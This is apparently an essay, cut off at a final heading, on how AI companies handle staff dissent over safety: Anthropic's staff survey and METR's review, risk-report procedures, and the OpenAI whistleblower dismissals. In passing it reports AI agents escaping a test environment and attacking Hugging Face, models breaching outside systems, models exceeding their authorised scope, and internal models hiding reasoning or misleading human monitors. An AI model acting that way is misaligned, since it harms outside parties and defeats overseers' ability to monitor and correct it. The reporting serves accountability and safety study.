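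The follow-up has made the result less accurate, even though everyone acted honestly and felt no pressure. If 2 of the remaining 6 also back down because a personal message makes them doubt themselves, the count falls to 4, half the true number.

METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided the bias by sending 11 more messages. In a larger survey, a company could question a random sample from both sides and publish the first answers next to the final ones.

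### What else METR criticised

METR's most serious objections to the survey would apply even without the follow-up. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to tick the same box as someone who put the chance at 40%. Anthropic could therefore have received 16 reassuring answers from people who thought the danger was substantial, yet it concluded that the risk was "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

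The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that called for stricter safeguards under its older policy. The key question appeared in a table of questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, but didn't object to staff knowing the survey's purpose.

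The sample was also small. If 17% of all technical staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Errors like this make a median estimate of 100% hard to interpret. They don't always hide danger, though, since these developers overestimated how useful AI was.

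Two further objections concern the argument that Anthropic built on the survey:

- AI research could speed up enormously before a model replaced all the researchers, for instance if models ran every experiment and people only chose the overall direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, but did not argue explicitly that dangerous automation would appear there first.

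METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the original report. The conclusion was probably right, but a company deciding whether to launch a model doesn't yet have evidence from months of public use.

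The survey question had one advantage: it concerned the next three months, so Anthropic could have checked by the summer whether anyone had turned Opus 4.6 into a substitute for an entry-level researcher. If the survey had asked for percentages instead of ticked boxes, Anthropic could also have scored each person's forecast.

### What changed by August

Anthropic continued to rely on staff experience as its models improved. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported the model's test results, included another internal survey. According to a passage quoted in a forum thread started by andsoitis, Anthropic concluded that the model could not automate AI research. It based this conclusion mainly on staff's extensive use of the model in their daily work, and held it "with less confidence than for any prior model".

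The next risk report came out on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

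The threshold had changed since the February survey, which asked about replacing one entry-level researcher. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The second condition covers some of the acceleration that METR said was missing from the February argument.

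Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers had begun to say that models might replace junior employees within several months. In February, those answers would have been alarming. The new threshold is the replacement of the company's whole research staff, and the answers suggest that models are well short of that. The change is defensible because a model that can do a junior researcher's work is much less dangerous than one that can run a laboratory. But Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

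By then Anthropic also had a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that people at the company had already solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The company can therefore measure progress again, although the 85% threshold is another judgement by insiders.

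Even a good survey can't supply facts that the staff don't have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, and that in August Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. More precise probability estimates from staff would not have prevented this mistake unless someone surveyed knew the filters were off. So a company could also ask staff whether they know of any safeguard that isn't working as the company's report describes.

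### How a doubt travels through a risk report

Anthropic's policy sets out how to include staff views in each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members own no Anthropic shares, receive these views near the end of the process.

| Step | What Anthropic commits to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts on each subject assess the risks and write the report | Whether they write down separate estimates first |
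| Feedback | Staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence | Whether anyone replies to them |
| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with the feedback and decide | Whether they explain why they rejected an objection |
| Notification | The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the feedback | Whether they respond to the feedback |
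| Publication | Anthropic publishes the report and discloses that each redaction exists | Whether the public learns that staff disagreed |
| Internal release | At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted report | How and when they should object |

The procedure guards against a manager who hides criticism, because the directors see the feedback as well as the report. But they normally see it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The 200 employees also receive the final version, so their objections may come too late to change anything but the next report.

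Anthropic doesn't have to publish dissenting views or answer them. In February, it acknowledged that its staff had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause the largest harms it described. It did not give the range of their estimates. A range of 1% to 50% would be a much stronger reason for caution than a range of 1% to 3%.

The company could publish the range of estimates without names, together with the strongest objection and a reply. However, some objections would reveal secrets, and some people would write less frankly if they expected the public to read their words. The chief executive could still give objectors a private written answer.

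### Colleagues assigned to find the flaws

When a company asks all its staff for feedback, each person can leave it to others to speak up, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma. Anthropic tried a more reliable method in October 2025, when two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed a risk report by their colleagues. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the employees' review with the report, as well as an independent review by METR.

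Naming two reviewers avoids that dilemma, and publishing their review gives them a reason to be thorough. They also know more about the company's models than most outsiders could. But they work for Anthropic and may not actually disagree with the authors. The company could choose at least one reviewer who had privately estimated a higher risk than the authors did.

Anthropic's internal reviews later became harder for outsiders to see. In 2026, METR read internal reviews of two Anthropic reports, the February risk report and one on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and listed those reviews among its non-public evidence. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic staff examined the February report's argument, but not whether any of them objected to the survey before METR did.

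Anthropic has also had its own AI criticise its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report includes an official review by Claude, which raised a concern about the evidence that the models' misalignment is limited. A company that knows what it will measure may train models that do well on those measures without being safer. A favourable review from Claude would be weak evidence, since the report assesses models of the same family.

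OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's review councils also examine safety evidence, but neither company appears to publish its internal reviewers' criticisms. However, when OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it published outside experts' recommendations on its testing methods and explained why it had not adopted some of them. An AI company could respond publicly to its own employees' criticisms in the same way.

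### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers can learn more about a staff survey than the company has disclosed. Anthropic had said publicly that five people changed or clarified their answers to its February survey. When METR reviewed the survey, it also obtained the wording and learned about the missing response. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood in April and another that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections, and recommended the first to readers. If it had published only the second, without mentioning the corrections, few people would have noticed that Anthropic had miscounted.

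The review came too late to influence the model's launch. METR began it on 6 March, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and published it on 8 May. METR's March review of the sabotage report also came after the release, although METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. Such reviews can improve the next assessment, but they would have to start much earlier to prevent a bad release.

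Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report. It did not veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. Anthropic's policy now lets reviewers in its formal process publish their concerns freely as long as they protect confidential information. But the policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted important information from the public report.

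In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for a review in other cases and the right to approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust didn't ask for a review in August, even though Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk. He thinks it should ask for one next time.

METR obtained better terms for a wider pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

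Publication became an issue again after Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to a full report on three incidents, including all of METR's findings, and to say when it would be published.

### Moving the evaluators inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Neither company appears to have published findings from evaluators working under these pledges.

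METR's progress report of June 2026 describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August risk report, a METR staff member also tested the company's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic judged none of them as severe as those it already knew about. That was partly reassuring about how well Anthropic understood its own weaknesses, but it also meant that the company had not yet fixed the worst ones it knew about.

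Unlike METR, which reviewed the survey from outside, an evaluator inside the company could see the original answers, talk to all 16 respondents and hear about an odd result just before a launch. If her pay also didn't depend on the model's release, she would have less to lose by taking that result seriously.

An outsider placed at an AI company might still come to see its problems as her colleagues there do, as may have happened to the Boeing employees who worked for the aviation regulator. To reduce this risk, her own organisation could pay her, rotate the staff it places and decide whether to renew her placement. The company would need to agree in advance which systems she can inspect, whom she can warn before a launch and what she can publish without its permission. If it can end her access whenever it dislikes a finding, she will have much the same reason to keep quiet as its own staff.

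## What happened when staff at AI companies objected?

An evaluator deciding whether to object will probably care more about what happened to the last colleague who objected than about her company's written procedure. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most date from 2026. Employees have usually described events in detail, while the companies have said little.

### Two departures in 2024

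Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He also complained that safety culture had taken second place to shiny products, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported in *OpenAI продовжує трясти*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

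Three months later, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He had taken over OpenAI's safety work after Leike's team closed. Unlike Leike, he said that the leadership had been very committed to investing in alignment, and that a lack of support was not his reason for leaving.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI really fired him for taking concerns about the company's security to its board, which OpenAI denies.

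### "The tests have to go ahead"

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

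The two employees put their concern in writing directly to people with the power to act on it. The reported answer was about the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough. According to an AI-generated summary published with a reprint of the article, OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

Later events suggest that the employees had found a real weakness. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated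 Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Better monitoring might have stopped the attack, but OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what had happened, and a replay of one attack doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise on an ordinary day.

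Judging OpenAI's executives only by what happened next would be unfair. Suppose they receive 50 serious warnings a year, and each has a 2% chance of coming before a major incident. The chance that at least one will is 64%, so a journalist could later find a warning that seemed to have been ignored even if the executives had weighed all 50 carefully. The stronger criticism is that they apparently didn't weigh this one. If they had checked the monitoring and found it adequate, they would have had a reason for their decision, even though they would have been wrong.

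OpenAI may also have missed a chance to disclose the warnings. On 31 August it replied to Representative Greg Casar's questions about its security. Casar and 19 other House Democrats later complained that the reply had not mentioned the warnings.

### A letter with 1,386 names

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Jasmine Wang, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at such companies.

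Each signatory took a smaller risk than someone objecting alone, because a company can't easily punish hundreds of its own researchers. The letter also addressed the US government rather than any one employer, so a chief executive could support its request without admitting that his own company had done wrong. In September, both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed the idea of pacing AI research.

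Their endorsement didn't commit either company to slow down alone. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. This is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down together, but it also means the signatories had won agreement on a principle without yet changing what their employers were building.

### Three resignations, and two people who stayed

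Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". He said that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). His complaint is general, so an outsider can't check it against a particular decision.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's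 resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with parts of what he had said:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science and had reviewed his colleagues' sabotage report the year before, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning AI far more intelligent than people.
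- Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all think AI could be catastrophic, but only Coxon left, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of how worried a company's staff are. Hubinger and Marks also made it harder to dismiss Coxon as an unhappy former employee, much as having one ally made it easier for Asch's participants to resist a majority.

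Coxon objected to the race itself, so none of the procedures for dissent covered so far would have satisfied him. Even if Anthropic had corrected every flaw in its risk reports, he would still have had a reason to leave.

David Robinson criticised something OpenAI could more easily change. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, which CNA summarised on 3 October, he argued that the time for trial and error was over and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

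OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, which made cars safer while people continued to drive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This comparison works if early failures are small enough to learn from, and Robinson thinks that may no longer be true. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him. It came from models under test, so a cautious release would not have prevented it. OpenAI learned from the failure, but outsiders had already suffered the damage.

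### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the direction of AI development. Most of what outsiders know about the events comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began over chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Monitors can read this text to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, that urged companies to keep this monitoring possible. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps.

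Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Balesni then wrote a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

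Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack. He had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

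On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

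The table gives the researchers' version of what OpenAI told them, and their answers.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through channels the company had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI did not say which messages were wrong |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
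| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express published in full, the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it had supported the three researchers' work and encouraged them to speak up. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel but its use was not the only reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. All three deny sharing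 confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

### Can both accounts be partly true?

The researchers could have broken a rule, as OpenAI says, and still have lost their jobs because of their opinions, as they say. This would be the case if the company overlooked the same breach by less critical employees.

Some facts favour the researchers, who say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. That would be odd if the policies and the breach were both clear. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites Aschenbrenner's dismissal as a reason to distrust OpenAI's account, but accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little.

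Other facts favour OpenAI. It had known the researchers' views for months and still gave Korbak a sensitive role in the METR investigation. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company also had reason to worry about secrets, since authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings.

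The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security practice. Suppose 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent employees in his position would turn them on. An investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that someone was the leaker should raise that estimate only to 14% after finding them. But disappearing messages also erase records that could have cleared an innocent person, so a company can reasonably forbid them for work. It then matters whether OpenAI had told staff not to use them before it investigated them.

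Balesni himself has considered an innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he wrote that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Exhausted people at a company that had just had a leak might treat ordinary conduct as suspicious without wanting to silence anyone.

The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people whom security staff questioned. If some had used Signal in the same way, and OpenAI dismissed the critics but kept the others, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely. If their opinions made no difference to whom it dismissed, OpenAI's explanation would become much more likely. OpenAI has this information, but it is not public.

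### What happened after the dismissals?

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue to talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

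On 29 October, Casar's group asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any answers.

OpenAI did act on the first request, signing agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their researchers may get access to source code, training data and conversations with OpenAI's staff, ITPro reports. This counts against Korbak's fear that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from outside review.

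The terms may still limit what employees' doubts can achieve. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. But if an employee says that a manager ignored her warning and no document proves it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable, and he argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

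An outside assessor also depends on staff who are willing to talk. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to third parties or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey that would test his claim. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI's account were true. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can protect themselves only by avoiding all outsiders, including those they are supposed to help.

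A company can reduce this fear without revealing anything about the people it dismissed. Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic researcher in Balesni's position would know that she could discuss with METR how the company monitors its models, but not the models' internal design.

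Staff continued to talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to a summary of the report in International Business Times UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The dismissed researchers had warned about this kind of problem.

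Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that its sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even when this was costly, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

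Many staff have voiced their disagreement publicly but anonymously, perhaps because they have lost faith in internal channels, or because they have used those channels and want public support as well.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also shelved a launch for safety reasons in the week it dismissed the researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

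This is the clearest public case in 2026 of OpenAI delaying a launch because of unwelcome test results. Someone had to run the tests, report the results accurately and persuade the leadership that they mattered. The executives who accepted the delay had reportedly put the schedule first a few months earlier.

There are at least two possible explanations for the difference. Executives may find a failed test more persuasive than an email about monitoring, because they can see what went wrong. Or the Hugging Face attack may have given OpenAI more to lose, since another escape would have come while the company was already under intense scrutiny. If the second explanation is right, the decision is weak evidence of how executives would treat a warning when the company was under less scrutiny.

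The case shows that OpenAI can act on bad news, but not that it will listen to a dissenter when the tests are ambiguous.

### How much can outsiders learn from these cases?

Companies rarely publicize internal objections that succeed. If an evaluator persuades her manager to repeat a test and the team fixes the problem, nobody resigns and no journalist hears about it. The number of public disputes is therefore a poor measure of how often a company listens to its staff.

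| | Company where staff speak freely | Company where staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Objections in a year | 200 | 50 |
| Objections that managers wrongly reject | 20 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Wrongly rejected objections that become public | 5 (25%) | 5 (20%) |

Anthropic had fewer public disputes than OpenAI in 2026, but this is not enough to conclude that it handles dissent better. Newspapers could report five scandals at each of two companies even if managers at one were five times as likely to reject a good objection.

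People who leave are not a random sample of staff. They may be the most worried, have the best alternative jobs, or have lost an argument in which most of their colleagues disagreed with them. Those who stay include people who disagree with the company but hope to change it, people who can't afford to leave, and people who think the critics are wrong. Schulman, who praised OpenAI's commitment, and Robinson, who condemned its culture, both left.

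Individual cases can still show what is possible. If the New York Times report is accurate, a clear written warning can reach OpenAI's top executives and change nothing, though nobody can say how often this happens.

Dismissals are the hardest cases to assess. Employers often can't disclose personnel facts without invading someone's privacy or weakening their own position in a possible lawsuit, and a company hiding retaliation can give the same reasons for its silence. Companies could instead publish figures that identify nobody, such as the share of staff who formally objected to a safety decision and were still employed a year later. If 70% of objectors remained, compared with 85% of colleagues in similar jobs, someone independent should find out why. The gap wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who already want to leave may also be more willing to object.

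## How much power should a dissenter have?

An evaluator can object without losing her job and still change nothing. The effect of her objection depends partly on what the company lets her do. In the hypothetical hacking case, she finds the score of nine on the Thursday before a Tuesday launch. The company could give her any of five rights.

| Right | What she could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
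| To be heard | Tell the leadership about the score | They can ignore her |
| To a written answer | Make them explain why they are going ahead | They can write an empty answer |
| To appeal | Ask someone outside the launch team to rule | The ruling may come after Tuesday |
| To delay | Postpone the launch for a few days | Unfounded objections waste time |
| To stop | Block the launch until she is satisfied | One mistaken person can overrule everyone |

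### A hearing, an answer and an appeal

The right to be heard leaves the decision with leadership, so nobody can use it to obstruct a launch, but it may also achieve little. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That week, Sam Altman told his staff only that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

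If dissenters have a right to a written answer, an executive has to find a reason and sign it. If each answer takes an hour, 100 objections a year would take about two and a half working weeks. Company lawyers may dislike this right because a court could later demand the answers, and their advice could turn every answer into the same cautious paragraph. An answer is harder to fake if it has to address a particular result, such as the score of nine.

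An appeal lets a dissenter take the question to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date, as with the nuclear regulator's outside panels. But an outsider usually knows less about the model than the team she may overrule, and her ruling is of little use if the company launches before she makes it. A right to appeal before a launch therefore needs to include some right to delay the launch.

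### Workers who can stop the job

At Toyota, a worker who notices a problem on the production line can pull an "andon cord" to call a team leader. *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (Lean Blog, 2026) explains that the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. Lean Blog (2012) describes a visit to a Toyota plant where workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the line stopped only once. The plant had about one team leader for every eight workers.

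Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, a practitioner's blog, reports 5,000 cord pulls a day at Toyota's Kentucky plant, or two and a half for each vehicle built. The number comes from the plant's virtual tour, and published counts differ widely. A safety team could copy the combination of an easy signal and a quick check. Without team leaders to do the checking, the line would keep stopping or people would learn not to pull the cord.

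Many employers in dangerous industries also give workers "stop-work authority", which lets anyone halt a job that looks unsafe. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, lists reasons workers don't use it, such as being new or hearing from colleagues that they have always done the job this way. An expert it quotes wants complete immunity for people who stop work, but thinks they should use the power sparingly, as a last line of defence.

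*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a water utility where stopping work was routine. During the three-month study, one of the researchers rode along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, for example because another crew had better tools or because the job would outlast their shift. They didn't think of this as a safety decision, and nobody asked them to justify it.

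Written rules had much less effect. The researcher saw only one checklist requirement lead a crew to stop, when a job turned out to be inside a rail corridor and needed a railway observer. Crews saw no point in stopping over a requirement they considered impossible to meet, because the next crew would face the same problem. They were also reluctant to stop once they had dug a hole, or when a job was urgent and no other crew was free.

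The study covered only one organisation, and repairs such as fixing a leaking pipe can often wait. Still, it suggests that people stop more readily when they can see another way to get the job done. An evaluator may find it easier to propose releasing the model only to vetted customers while another team repeats the test than to demand that the company cancel the launch. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that stopping depends on the circumstances as well as on each worker's willingness.

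The Canadian province of Ontario gives workers a legal right to refuse dangerous work. The employer investigates first, and a government inspector follows up if the two sides can't agree, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *When the requirements are not met*. Ontario had fewer than four refusals a week in early 2020, but Toronto Star (2020) reported 83 in one week of March as the pandemic spread. *Majority of Canadians’ Work Refusal Claims Being Denied Amid COVID-19*, a law firm's article, reports that the province denied 277 of the 278 refusals related to COVID-19 between March and June.

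Many workers may have refused because they were afraid of the virus in general, not because their own workplace was unusually dangerous. But a researcher told PressProgress, a Canadian news site, that the lack of successful refusals showed the province was interpreting the right to refuse too strictly. The labour ministry had also set up an internal committee to oversee its inspectors' enforcement during the pandemic.

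The right to stop unsafe work mainly protects the worker who uses it, which limits the comparison with AI safety teams. If an employer finds a job safe but the worker is still uneasy, an expert in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* suggests moving her to a more comfortable environment. That helps someone who is afraid of heights, but moving a worried evaluator to another project would not protect the people she thinks the model could harm.

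### What would a right to delay cost?

Suppose a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a pause in a company's work. If a pause always catches a real danger, pausing for objections does less harm on average than ignoring them whenever more than 2% are sound.

| Sound objections out of 100 | Cost of pausing for all 100 | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 250 | Gain of 150 |
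| 1 | 100 | 50 | Loss of 50 |

In general, the threshold is the cost of a pause divided by the harm it would prevent. If the investigation during a pause finds only half of the real dangers, the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%.

If five objections in 100 are sound, the company gains from pausing even though the other 95 are wrong. A manager therefore can't show that pauses are wasteful just by pointing out that most worries come to nothing. Punishing people for unfounded objections would also backfire, because an evaluator who sees a 10% chance of a real danger should ask for a pause even though she expects to be wrong nine times in ten. Havinga and colleagues cite the view that organisations need to support people who stop work even when they turn out to be wrong.

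The company can do better by checking each objection before pausing, as Toyota does. Suppose each check costs 0.1 units, and 90% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones pass. If the company pauses only for objections that pass, it gains about 14 units when one objection is sound, compared with a loss of 50 if it pauses for every objection. When five are sound, it gains about 190 units instead of 150.

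The result depends heavily on who does the checking. Suppose the checker wants to launch on Tuesday and recognises only 30% of sound objections, while dismissing 95% of unsound ones. If five of the 100 objections are sound, the company gains about 59 units, much less than if it had paused for all 100 without checking.

### When people object for other reasons

Someone who opposes all advanced AI could use a right to delay against every launch, and a manager could use it to hold up a rival's project. If such people add 200 unfounded objections to the original 100, of which five were sound, pausing for every objection loses 300 units and still saves only 250.

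The company could require each objector to name a test that could settle the matter, and end the delay when the result arrives. This would be better than limiting everyone to two delays a year, because an evaluator who has used both may then discover the most serious problem of her career. A determined opponent could still cause trouble, but each delay would last only as long as its test.

Managers can be strategic too. If they schedule the safety review for the last Friday before a launch, every pause will look expensive.

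### When the size of the harm is the dispute

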